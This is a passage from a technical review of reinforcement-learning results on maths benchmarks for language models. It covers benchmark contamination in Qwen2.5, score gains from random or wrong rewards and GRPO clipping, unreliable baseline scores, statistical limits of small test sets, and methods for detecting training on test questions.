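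This is causal evidence that some of the new successes depend on a pathway that the model does not use in the same way on fresh problems, but the other 109 answers survived. Yan, Li and colleagues also define a leaked question loosely, as any question that went from wrong to right. In another of their tests, the untrained model already got 78% of such MATH-500 questions right, so many of the changes may reflect chance or format. They also treat Minerva as contaminated. They chose it because its scores shifted so much in training, although the original audit found almost no reproduction there.

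### Disputes over the wider explanation

Beyond the audit, Wu and colleagues argued that contamination is the main reason even random rewards raise Qwen's scores. They supported this with reinforcement learning on freshly generated arithmetic, where only correct rewards gave steady gains. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that explanation because they also saw gains from random rewards in a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. However, they describe both the Llama base model and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500, which weakens their counterexample. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, have a stronger case because they found gains on synthetic arithmetic problems in some OLMo-2 models. Neither study disputes the finding that Qwen2.5 can reproduce the questions.

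Contamination of one benchmark does not necessarily explain gains on another. Hübotter and colleagues consider contamination a less likely explanation for their results because their method also improved scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark designed to avoid it.

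## Random and wrong rewards that raise benchmark scores

Qwen2.5 also improves on MATH-500 when the reward is unrelated to the right answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned by coin flip and obtained almost three-quarters of the gain that true labels gave. A high score after label-free training is therefore weak evidence that the reward was good.

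### Five rewards for the same questions

Shao and colleagues trained on a large public collection of mathematics problems, not on the test questions, so none of their runs is leaked-label RL. Each run used GRPO with 16 responses per question for 300 steps, and only the reward rule changed between runs. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | Responses that earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
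|---|---|---|
| True labels | Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that matched the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | Those that matched a most common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | About half of all responses, picked by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with anything at all in the answer box | 13.8 |

For the "wrong answers" run, they kept only questions on which the vote was wrong, so training never rewarded a correct response. (Picking out those questions takes the true labels, so this run is not label-free in the strict sense.)

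Shao and colleagues also rewarded responses at random with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, and the model eventually reached a similar score each time. At 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups contain a rewarded response, so each update depends on about one of the 64 questions in that step. A probability of zero produced no change, as expected, because every advantage is then zero.

The format, wrong-answer and random rewards helped less on newer questions. On AIME 2024, each of these rewards added about 10 points, while true labels added 15.3. On AIME 2025, which is more recent than the model, true labels were clearly ahead, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

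The gain also largely disappeared in other model families. Shao and colleagues repeated the runs on eight more models. The wrong-answer reward still helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but with spurious rewards, the scores of Llama and OLMo2 models almost always stayed flat or fell. TTRL, run on the same range of models, worked consistently on Qwen and often failed elsewhere. Some of the Qwen gain may also come from a low starting score, since Chandak, Goel and Prabhu list Shao and colleagues' paper among those whose figures disagree with official or standardised evaluations.

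### Existing habits, such as reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues think that reinforcement learning brings out habits the model picked up in pre-training. Their main example is what they call code reasoning. Before any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes Python in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, even though nothing runs the code, and then makes up the program's output itself. It gets 60.9% of those answers right, against 28.0% of the answers without code. (One of the paper's tables has 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.)

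With most of the rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to about 90% within 15 steps, while with random rewards it rose more slowly, to 95.6%. Averaged over the rewards, 58.3% of the total gain came from questions on which the model switched from plain language to code. With true labels, code use rose at first and then fell, while accuracy in plain language improved, so these runs probably taught the model something more than to use code.

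The habit of writing code in answers also explains some of the differences between models. Qwen2.5-7B uses code in 92.2% of its answers but is less accurate with it (39.9%) than without it (61.5%), and almost all of its gain came from switching away from code. Some Llama models never write code for these problems, so they have no such habit for training to strengthen or remove.

Correlations like these could have another cause, so Shao and colleagues manipulated the use of Python directly. They made each response begin with a sentence proposing to solve the problem in Python. Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% and lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. They also withheld the reward from any response that contained Python. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong-answer reward helped on MATH-500 as much as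 before, so code can't be the only habit involved. A reward for not repeating the same string more than ten times also raised the model's score.

They suggest two further reasons why rewarding wrong answers can raise scores. Many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so rewarding matches still reinforces reasoning that is mostly sound. Also, a response can match any label only if it states a final answer that the program can read.

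### How clipping can give a coin flip a direction

It is harder to explain why random rewards have any consistent effect, because the advantage they give each response averages to zero. If most responses are correct, then most of the rewarded ones are correct, but so are most of the unrewarded ones. GRPO pushes the unrewarded responses down by the same total amount as it pushes the rewarded ones up, so the effect can't be explained just by most rewarded responses being correct.

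Shao and colleagues point to a detail of GRPO called clipping, which limits how far one batch of responses can move the model. Their set-up makes eight successive updates from each batch. Let R be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the batch. For advantage A, GRPO maximises

min(R·A, clip(R, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of it, and ε is 0.2. If A is positive, the upward push on the token stops once R exceeds 1.2. If A is negative, the downward push stops once R is below 0.8.

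Under a coin flip, upward and downward pushes are equally strong on average, so they cancel as long as R stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2 only the downward pushes remain, and below 0.8 only the upward ones. Clipping therefore tends to return a token to its band, but the band is not equally easy to leave for all tokens:

| Probability when sampled | Lower edge | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
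| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

A token that starts at a probability of 0.85 can never trigger the downward push for rising too far, because its upper limit is 1.02 and no probability can exceed 1. It can still trigger the upward push for falling too far. A token that starts at 0.5 can leave its band on either side. Wu and colleagues use these two values to connect clipping with memorisation. They find that tokens in correct MATH-500 answers typically have high probabilities, which they attribute to contamination, while 0.5 is typical for new ten-step arithmetic problems. Random rewards would then strengthen the memorised answers without affecting the arithmetic.

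This argument looks at one token at a time, and it overstates the asymmetry. Suppose there are only two options, with probabilities 0.85 and 0.15. If the first rises to 0.90, the second falls to 0.10, which is below its lower edge of 0.12, and clipping pushes it back up. If the first falls to 0.80, the second rises to 0.20, which is above its upper edge of 0.18, and clipping pushes it back down. For a model that turns raw scores into probabilities with a softmax, as is usual, the strengths of these two pushes are in the ratio 0.10 × 0.90 to 0.20 × 0.80, or 0.09 to 0.16. Clipping therefore pushes in both directions, but more strongly towards the likelier option.

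Oertell, Zhan and colleagues showed the tilt without a language model. They used a two-armed bandit, a problem with two actions to choose from, and made both equally good on average. REINFORCE, the standard policy-gradient method, did not drift towards either action, while GRPO drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start. In an earlier experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with random rewards. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that follow the true gradient. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another, so the tilt does not guarantee an improvement.

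### Doubts about clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues reject clipping as the source of the gains. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping was active for at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the ordinary part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ordinary part averages zero under random rewards. Much of it therefore cancels over hundreds of steps, while a small push that always goes the same way accumulates.

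Their experiments are stronger evidence. Random rewards often improved the MATH-500 score when clipping was off, and the score sometimes fell when it was on. Shao and colleagues had also switched clipping off and saw no robust gain on average, although a few of those runs reached high accuracy. The two groups used different prompts and training software, which may explain the disagreement. Either way, a single run can improve without clipping because sixteen coin-flip rewards per question make the updates very noisy, and some of that noise reinforces useful behaviour.

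Chen, Li and colleagues propose instead that stronger models suffer less from random rewards. Suppose that n of the G responses to a question are correct. They define the damage as the advantage that correct responses should have received and did not, leaving out the division by the standard deviation, and prove that on average it equals

n(G − n) / G

With 16 responses, the damage is 4 when eight are correct, 3 when twelve are correct and 1.75 when fourteen are. They take this as the reason that stronger models train more smoothly and are more likely to gain. But the same formula gives the total advantage that correct responses would have received under true labels. Random rewards therefore remove the whole signal on average, however strong the model is, and a strong model loses less only because it had less signal to lose. The formula is also symmetric, so the damage is the same with four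 correct responses as with twelve. It can help explain why some training curves are steadier than others, but it doesn't explain why scores rise.

In practice, a model's strength seems to affect whether random rewards raise its score. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping. Training then became unstable and accuracy dropped sharply. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is weaker and possibly just as contaminated, did not make similar gains.

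### Random rewards on fresh arithmetic

If random rewards work by helping a model recall memorised answers, they should not help with new problems. Wu and colleagues tested this with RandomCalculation, a program that builds arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and from their fractions, squares and cubes. They used 1,000 expressions with 5 calculation steps and 1,000 with 10, and split each set into 700 for training and 300 for validation.

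The answers often have many decimal places, so a reward for exact matches would almost always be zero. Wu and colleagues gave partial credit instead. For a model's answer a and a correct answer b,

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is now just a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 100 and the model says 100.2, it loses 0.1 for the absolute error and 0.001 for the relative error, and earns 0.899.

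With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and ended above the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards and rewards for common wrong answers made training unstable and produced at most small gains on 5-step problems, which faded on 10-step ones. Performance collapsed when better answers earned lower rewards. Wu and colleagues conclude that mathematical strength cannot explain the MATH-500 gains, since the same model made no reliable gains from random or wrong rewards on these problems.

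They also compared the model's responses before and after training. On MATH-500, the overlap in wording (ROUGE-L) was 0.60 with random rewards and 0.56 with correct ones, compared with 0.25 and 0.19 on 10-step arithmetic. They read the high overlap on MATH-500 as a sign of recall, but a model's responses would also stay similar on problems it already had a settled way of solving.

RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in difficulty as well as contamination. Its problems are long calculations with awkward decimals, which the model does poorly on even before training. If random and wrong rewards help only on tasks the model already handles well, they would fail here even without a difference in contamination. The small gains on AIME 2025 are similarly ambiguous because those questions were both new and hard.

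Yan, Li and colleagues looked for signs of recall inside the model. At several points during training on wrong answers, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's perplexity fell for the correct answers but rose for the full text of question and answer. In Llama and OLMo models, it rose for both. They then copied internal activity from the trained Qwen model into the untrained one, a layer at a time. This restored much of the trained model's accuracy up to layers 18–20, but the effect stopped abruptly at layer 21. They conclude that the middle layers trigger the retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. Together with their neuron experiment, this is decent evidence that recall contributes to the MATH-500 results. But they also saw a slight improvement on LiveMathBench, their clean control. Correct,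 wrong and random rewards all improved accuracy on the same subset of its questions, which they attribute to format and to abilities the model already had.

### Gains on tasks without contamination

*Mirage or Method?* provides more direct evidence that memorisation alone doesn't explain these gains. In it, Wu, Wang and colleagues link success with imperfect rewards to a model's pass@k. They tried random rewards on KOR-Bench's Operation problems, which neither Qwen nor Llama seems to have memorised. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 27.2% to 53.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 60.4% to 69.2%. Rewarding wrong answers raised the scores more, to 60.8% and 70.0%. TTRL had also helped Llama on these problems. On MATH-500, which Llama handles less well, random rewards lowered its score by 5.7 points.

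The match with pass@k is not perfect. Wu, Wang and colleagues class the SynLogic puzzles as a poor fit for Qwen2.5-7B, yet random rewards raised its score on them from 1.5% to 10.2%. These runs trained on other SynLogic puzzles, so Qwen may have learned how to format a puzzle answer, and that may also account for most of its gain on Operation. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion from a simplified setting, where success depends on whether the base model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability.

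Mao and colleagues used the effect to measure models. They applied reinforcement learning to copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its training, using newly generated school-level word problems. Early in pre-training, neither correct nor random rewards helped much. By the end of the main stage of pre-training, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from a starting accuracy of 2.5%, while random rewards added 4.3 points. Shortly after training switched to a curated mixture of higher-quality and task-focused data, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points from a starting accuracy of 13.5%.

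Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four contributed little to that average. Across the twelve copies from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three copies.

Two of their experiments narrow down the cause. In one, they trained two neighbouring copies of the model on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. The later copy gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6 with one set of responses, and 13.7 and 2.9 with the other. The share of correct responses in a group was identical for both copies, so it cannot explain this difference. In the other experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they also removed the instruction,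 accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

A model cannot recall the answer to a string of random tokens, and the test problems were new, so these runs must have strengthened a general way of responding to maths prompts. Mao and colleagues accept that it could be superficial, such as more reliably producing answers that the model could already work out.

### What each account predicts on clean problems

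| Account | Expected effect of random rewards on clean problems | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Little or none, apart from format | No steady gain on RandomCalculation | Gains on Operation and on new word problems |
| Existing habits | A gain if the strengthened habit suits the problems | Asking for Python adds 15 points without training | Wrong answers still help on MATH-500 when code earns no reward |
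| Model-task alignment | A gain if pass@k is already high | Both Qwen and Llama gain on Operation | Qwen gains on SynLogic from a start of 1.5% |

Clipping concerns how random updates come to push a model in a consistent direction. It could strengthen a memorised answer as easily as a habit of writing code, so the table does not list it as a fourth row.

MATH-500 cannot separate the three accounts, because Qwen has seen many of the questions, has useful habits for them and is good at them. RandomCalculation and AIME 2025 cannot separate memorisation from alignment, because both accounts predict little gain there. Operation and the word problems of Mao and colleagues can, because they are uncontaminated and within the model's ability. Random rewards helped on both, so the effect does not require memorised answers, though they may well make it larger on MATH-500.

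The other two accounts are harder to tell apart and may describe the same thing. A model with a high pass@k and a low pass@1 can solve a problem but does so inconsistently, as it would if it used a habit only some of the time. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, calls the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. In the February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues give clipping as the explanation and warn that gains from random rewards need not reflect a real improvement in capability.

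### A random-reward control for leaked-label runs

Whichever account is right, a random-reward run measures how much the score rises without any information from the labels, even if the run trains on the test questions themselves. Mao and colleagues prove that a coin-flip reward, drawn independently of everything else, carries no information about which responses are correct. With the same coin flips, training would proceed identically even if every label in the benchmark were changed. The measurement is valid only if nobody uses test accuracy to choose the checkpoint or the best seed.

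The random-reward control changes the baseline for comparisons with leaked-label RL. Researchers usually judge a label-free method by the share of the labelled gain it achieves, measured from the untrained model. Measuring from the random-reward score instead excludes the part of the gain that any reward would have produced. The table does this for runs by Shao and colleagues (first row) and by Wu, Wang and colleagues, with gains in percentage points. These runs used labels from separate training questions, but the calculation would be the same for a leaked-label run.

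| Model and test set | Random | Votes | True labels | Votes' share, from untrained model | Votes' share, from random run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 21.4 | 27.1 | 29.1 | 93% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 16.7 | 28.6 | 30.2 | 95% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 26.4 | 29.2 | 55.2 | 53% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 8.7 | 1.3 | 41.1 | 3% | Below random |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 8.8 | 6.8 | 15.6 | 44% | Below random |

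On Operation, votes appear to give Qwen half the benefit of true labels, but random rewards gave nearly as much. Votes still look good on MATH-500, although only 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained in the first row depended on correct labels. If a label-free method finishes two points behind the labelled run, that gap should be compared with the 7.7 points, of which it is about a quarter, rather than with the full 29.1, of which it is 7%.

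A random-reward control needs more than one run, because Oertell and colleagues found that GRPO with random rewards raised the score with one seed and lowered it with another. Random rewards can also lower a model's score, as they did for Llama on MATH-500. Measuring gains from that lowered score would make every other method look better than it is, so the untrained model's score is the better baseline in such cases. A format reward is a useful second control because it captures the gain from readable answers without relying on chance.

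The control also does not remove undeclared contamination. A random-reward run on MATH-500 uses no labels, but it may only make Qwen2.5 more likely to give answers it memorised in pre-training. Repeating all the runs on new problems of similar difficulty would show how much of the random-reward gain depends on that exposure.

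## Starting scores, test-set size and unequal access in published comparisons

A reported gain depends on the starting score, which in this literature is often less reliable than the final score. Everyone who trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B downloads the same weights, but its MATH-500 score before training is 46.7% in the revised TTRL paper and 49.4% in the random-reward study by Shao and colleagues. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports 64.3%. Wu and colleagues got 72.2% when they gave the model only the questions, with no chat template. They too think the usual figure is probably too low.

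### Seven papers with low starting scores

*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) compares the starting scores in seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers with those in Alibaba's own releases or in the study by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the seven papers reported much lower starting scores. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did in the other evaluation. The likely causes are a format that the marking program cannot read, an unsuitable sampling temperature, a short output limit, or a prompt without worked examples, all of which can be fixed without training.

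The Baobao Algorithm Notes summary, *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, names all seven papers in the review. Two are *Spurious Rewards* and the one-example study by Wang and colleagues. Three reward a model's confidence in its own output: *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* and *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization*. VeriFree trains on reference answers without an answer-checking program. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* is the closest to TTRL because it rewards self-consistency and reports results as good as those from true labels. The summary is unreliable on at least one detail. It suggests that a temperature of about 0.1 lowered the starting score in the one-example study, but Wang and colleagues report using 0 for MATH-500 and 0.6 for the small competition sets.

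The table shows some gains recalculated from the starting scores that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured. The first two rows come from papers in the review, and this report adds the TTRL rows. Scores are in per cent and gains in percentage points.

| Training | Model and benchmark | Reported start | Re-measured start | After training | Reported gain | Gain from re-measured start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
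| Random rewards | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| One labelled example | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 21.9 |
| TTRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 46.7 | 64.3 | 83.4 | 36.7 | 19.1 |
| TTRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 20.7 | 40.2 | 27.3 | 19.5 |
| TTRL | Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 7.9 | 3.3 | 23.3 | 15.4 | 20.0 |

The last column subtracts a score in one evaluation from a score in another, which is the weak point of the review. Chandak and colleagues did not rerun the trained models, and a more forgiving evaluation might have raised those scores too. Hochlehnert and colleagues provide a partial check. They used the same set-up to measure Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three models that other groups had trained from it by reinforcement learning, and found gains of 12 to 15 points on MATH-500. The true-label run by Shao and colleagues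 ended at 78.5%, 14.2 points above the re-measured start, so the correction seems about right for that run.

Another objection is that Alibaba's official scores come from prompts with worked examples, while many of the trained models answered without any. Chandak and colleagues concede that the comparison is not fully fair, but reply that training which improves reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt. That is a reasonable test of new ability, but it is little help in judging which of two rewards is better.

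At least one of the seven papers now presents its gain differently. In a later version of their abstract, Wang and colleagues state that only 8.6 of their 37.6 points go beyond format correction, though they do not describe this as a reply to the review. Their gain is 37.6, 21.9 or 8.6 points, depending on which starting score one accepts.

Scores after training can be wrong too. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) re-measured 14 published scores of trained models, averaging 32 attempts per question. Eight of the published scores were higher than theirs and six were lower, but on AIME 2024 six of seven were higher. Open-RS3, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, scored 30.9%, compared with a published 46.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 29.7% for Open-RS3 and 28.7% for the model it was trained from, a gain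 of only one percentage point.

### The two versions of TTRL's AIME result

Switching from greedy decoding to sampled responses raised TTRL's relative gain on AIME 2024 from 159% to 211%, but the model gained about eight questions in both versions. It went from five correct answers to thirteen in the first version, and from an average of about 3.9 to 12.1 in the second. Zuo and colleagues took the first version's starting scores from another paper.

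Both percentages were in use at NeurIPS 2025, where the poster by Zuo and colleagues still showed the older one. Relative to the re-measured starting score of 20.7%, the revised final score of 40.2% would be a gain of 94%. Percentage gains over a low starting score are a poor way to report progress on 30 questions, because a difference of one question in the starting score changes them so much.

### The share of the gap recovered

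Comparisons with leaked-label RL often come down to one ratio, which the earlier discussion of random rewards also used:

share recovered = (label-free score − starting score) / (leaked-label score − starting score)

Suppose a model starts at 50% and reaches 80% when trained without labels and 84% when trained with leaked labels. The label-free method has recovered 30 of the 34 points gained with labels, or 88%. If the true starting score was 64%, the share drops to 16 of 20 points, or 80%, and if it was 76%, the share drops to 4 of 8, or 50%. In all three cases, the label-free run scores four points below the labelled one.

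Correcting only the starting score can also mislead, because all three scores have to come from the same evaluation. If the better evaluation gives a starting score of 64% but also raises the trained models' scores to 83% and 85%, the share is 19/21, or 90%, which is higher than the original figure. This mistake is easy to make with TTRL, because the revised paper reports its main results from sampled responses but uses greedy decoding for its further analysis of Qwen2.5-Math models. Taking the starting score from the main results and the ceiling from the labelled curve may therefore mix two measures.

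A low starting score inflates the apparent performance of weak methods most. In the runs by Shao and colleagues, which trained on separate questions, majority votes recovered 93% of the gain from true labels and random rewards recovered 74%. With the same final scores but a starting score of 64.3%, those shares would be 86% and 46%, and the format reward's share would fall from 47% to slightly below zero.

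### Latent improvement

Re-measuring every model is the best way to deal with a low starting score, but Hübotter and colleagues offer a way to limit the effect of formatting errors without changing the evaluation. They call a response well-formed if the grading program can extract an answer from it, and correct if its reasoning is right, whether or not the program can extract an answer. A response is accurate, and scores a point, only if it is both well-formed and correct.

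The probability of correct reasoning is therefore at least the measured accuracy. To get an upper limit, they assume that well-formed responses are no less likely to be correct than responses in general. Then

P(correct) ≤ P(accurate) / P(well-formed)

They apply the upper limit to the untrained model and the lower limit to the trained one. The difference is a lower bound on what they call latent improvement:

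latent improvement ≥ P(accurate after) − P(accurate before) / P(well-formed before)

TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 46.7% to 83.4%. If 70% of the untrained model's responses were well-formed (an invented figure), the model might have reasoned correctly up to 46.7 / 0.70 = 66.7% of the time. At least 16.7 of the 36.7 points gained would then come from better reasoning, and the other 20 could come from better formatting. Hübotter and colleagues, using their own training method, found a substantial latent improvement in Qwen3-8B, averaged over their benchmarks.

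The assumption may fail for the models in the TTRL experiments. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored lower on the easiest MATH-500 questions than on those of medium difficulty, and its longest responses were to the easiest ones. That suggests unreadable responses were concentrated on questions the model could solve. Suppose half of a benchmark is easy and half is hard. The model reasons correctly on 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones, but only 40% of its responses to the easy questions are readable, compared with 80% for the hard ones. If readability and correctness are unrelated within each half, 60% of all responses are readable and the measured accuracy is 30%, so the formula gives an upper limit of 50%, although the model reasons correctly 60% of the time. Applying the formula to each difficulty level separately would give the correct figure in this example.

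The bound also needs a strict marking program. If the program picks up a number or letter that the model did not intend as its answer, the response counts as well-formed and the untrained model's upper limit comes out too low. For mathematics, Hübotter and colleagues accept only boxed answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes a looser rule in Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation software, which reads a letter from the text when the label is a letter from A to E and the extracted answer is not. Latent improvement calculated with that rule would be unreliable on a benchmark such as GPQA-Diamond.

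Even a correctly calculated bound removes only the effect of readable answers, so a model that recalls more memorised answers or writes more of its solutions in Python will still show a latent improvement.

### What 30 and 500 questions can resolve

Suppose that a benchmark's n questions are a random sample of similar questions, and that a model answers a fraction p of such questions correctly. With one attempt per question, the standard error of its score is

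√(p(1 − p) / n)

That describes the uncertainty of one score. Two models that answer the same questions will agree on most of them, and only the disagreements can show which is better. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. The table uses assumed disagreement rates of 20% for AIME and 10% for MATH-500.

| | AIME | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 30 | 500 |
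| Score | 40% | 83% |
| Standard error of the score | 8.9 points | 1.7 points |
| 95% range | ±17.5 points | ±3.3 points |
| Disagreements | 6 | 50 |
| Narrowest split that chance would produce less than 5% of the time | 6 to 0 | 33 to 17 |
| Gap between the models at that split | 20 points | 3.2 points |

On AIME, a split of 5 to 1 or wider would happen by chance 22% of the time. A single run on 30 questions can therefore detect a gain as large as TTRL's 27 points, but it cannot distinguish a method five points below its ceiling from one that has reached it. MATH-500 is large enough to detect the 10.9-point gap between votes and true labels that Vakada and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-7B. The 1.3-point gap they found for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is too small to confirm with one pair of runs.

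Averaging several attempts per question removes only part of the uncertainty in a score. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 with ten random seeds. The scores averaged 20.7%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. For a single attempt at that score, the formula gives a standard error of 7.4 points. Subtracting variances leaves about 6.3 points from the choice of questions, which repeats cannot reduce. Averaging ten runs therefore lowers the total standard error only from 7.4 to about 6.5 points. Repeats are still worth doing because they make comparisons on those particular 30 questions much steadier, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten for benchmarks of this size.

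They also found variation that the formula leaves out. Changing the temperature moved some scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computer clusters moved an AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. Results also vary between training runs, which evaluating one trained model ten times does not measure.

### Unequal access to the test questions

Zuo and colleagues also compared TTRL with models that other groups had trained on large labelled datasets, and found similar scores. They acknowledged in the first version of their paper that this comparison seems unfair. Although TTRL used no labels, it trained on the test questions, and the other models did not.

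One advantage of TTRL is the extra computation it uses on the test questions. With 64 responses per vote and 10 passes, it sampled 640 responses to each MATH-500 question before the evaluation. On AIME 2024, with 80 passes, it sampled 5,120 per question. The other models were evaluated without this step. Tu and colleagues object to comparing one model's pass@k with another's pass@1. The imbalance here is similar, except that TTRL uses the extra attempts to update the model's weights, whereas pass@k counts them in the score.

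The adapted model has also practised on the same mixture of topics, difficulty and answer formats as the test. Its score is a fair estimate of how well the procedure would do if applied to another set of questions, but not of how well the resulting model would do on new questions without further training. The other models' scores estimate how well those models would do without further training. Adapting them to the test questions as well could make the scores comparable. When Wang and Heckel gave every model the same label-free training, most of the differences between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its fine-tuned variants disappeared.

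Each method in a comparison can have access to something the other lacks. Hübotter and colleagues compared TTRL with their own method, which uses the test questions to choose training problems and then trains on those problems with their true labels. On mathematics, their method scored higher with Qwen3-8B (59.2% against 52.6%), and TTRL scored higher with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 (69.5% against 64.8%). Neither result shows which algorithm is better, because TTRL trained on the test questions and the other method had true labels.

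Test labels can also affect the reported score through the evaluation. Hübotter and colleagues measured test accuracy every ten steps, smoothed it over three measurements and reported the highest value. The untrained model has no series of checkpoints to choose from, so reporting the highest value favours training of any kind. They also found and fixed a worse problem in a widely used evaluation package. For two programming benchmarks, the package had put some, and frequently all, of the private test cases into the prompt as examples, so a strong model could pass by handling each case separately.

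### Comparisons with equal access

To isolate the value of the labels, the runs with and without them should use the same questions, algorithm, number of steps and number of responses, and differ only in the reward. Researchers should choose the checkpoint in advance and evaluate the untrained model in the same way as the trained ones. Tu and colleagues ask for at least three seeds and for a curve of accuracy against the number of samples, k, to show whether a method's lead depends on one choice of k. A further run on separate labelled questions, like the one by Chen and colleagues, shows how much access to the test questions adds.

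None of this shows whether the benefit of training on the labels carries over to new questions. Testing that requires holding out half of the questions from training. The split of MATH-500 suggested earlier would give only a rough answer, because the two halves contain different questions. At a score of 84%, the difference between the scores on the two halves has a standard error of about 3.3 points.

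A crossover would be more precise. One copy of the model trains on half A and another on half B, and both answer all 500 questions. Each question gets one answer from a model that trained on it and one from a model that did not, so differences in difficulty between the halves cancel out. If one copy is right and the other wrong on 10% of questions, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points. To show where the labels help, the crossover could be run once with true labels and once with votes. If the labelled run leads only on questions it trained on, it learned those answers from the labels. If it leads equally on the held-out questions, it learned something more general.

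AIME is too small to divide in this way. If two models disagree on 20% of questions, resolving a five-point difference between them takes about 310 questions, or more than ten years of exams at 30 questions a year. Models are also more likely to have already seen the older exams.

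## Detecting test questions used in reinforcement learning

Researchers who use leaked-label RL as an upper bound disclose that they trained on the test questions. If a developer does the same without disclosing it, outsiders usually have only the finished model to examine. The truncated-question tests that revealed Qwen2.5's memorisation are of little use for detecting this training. Since late 2025, several groups have built detectors for it. The detectors do better than guessing in many tests, but none is accurate enough to show that a model trained on a particular question.

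### Why reinforcement learning leaves little trace in likelihoods

Pre-training and SFT adjust a model to minimise

loss = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token x_t of a training text, given the tokens before it. Training therefore makes the text itself more probable, and most detectors check whether a suspect text is unusually probable. The simplest measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. If a model gives every token of a text a probability of 0.5, its perplexity on that text is 2. At 0.8 per token, it is 1.25. Min-K%, a popular refinement, averages only the least probable tokens, because a memorised text should contain few surprises.

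In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own responses, which outsiders never see, so there is no fixed text to check. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, therefore applied the older detectors to a trained model's responses to suspect questions. That is a fair adaptation, but reinforcement learning also makes a model more confident in its responses to questions it was not trained on.

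In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this narrowing is specific to the training questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps and counted the three-word fragments of mathematical reasoning that kept recurring in its responses to the same question. Between steps 50 and 200, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 for training questions and from 840 to 3,476 for unseen ones. Because most of the narrowing also occurred on unseen questions, a detector has to rely on the difference between the two groups.

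### How Self-Critique works

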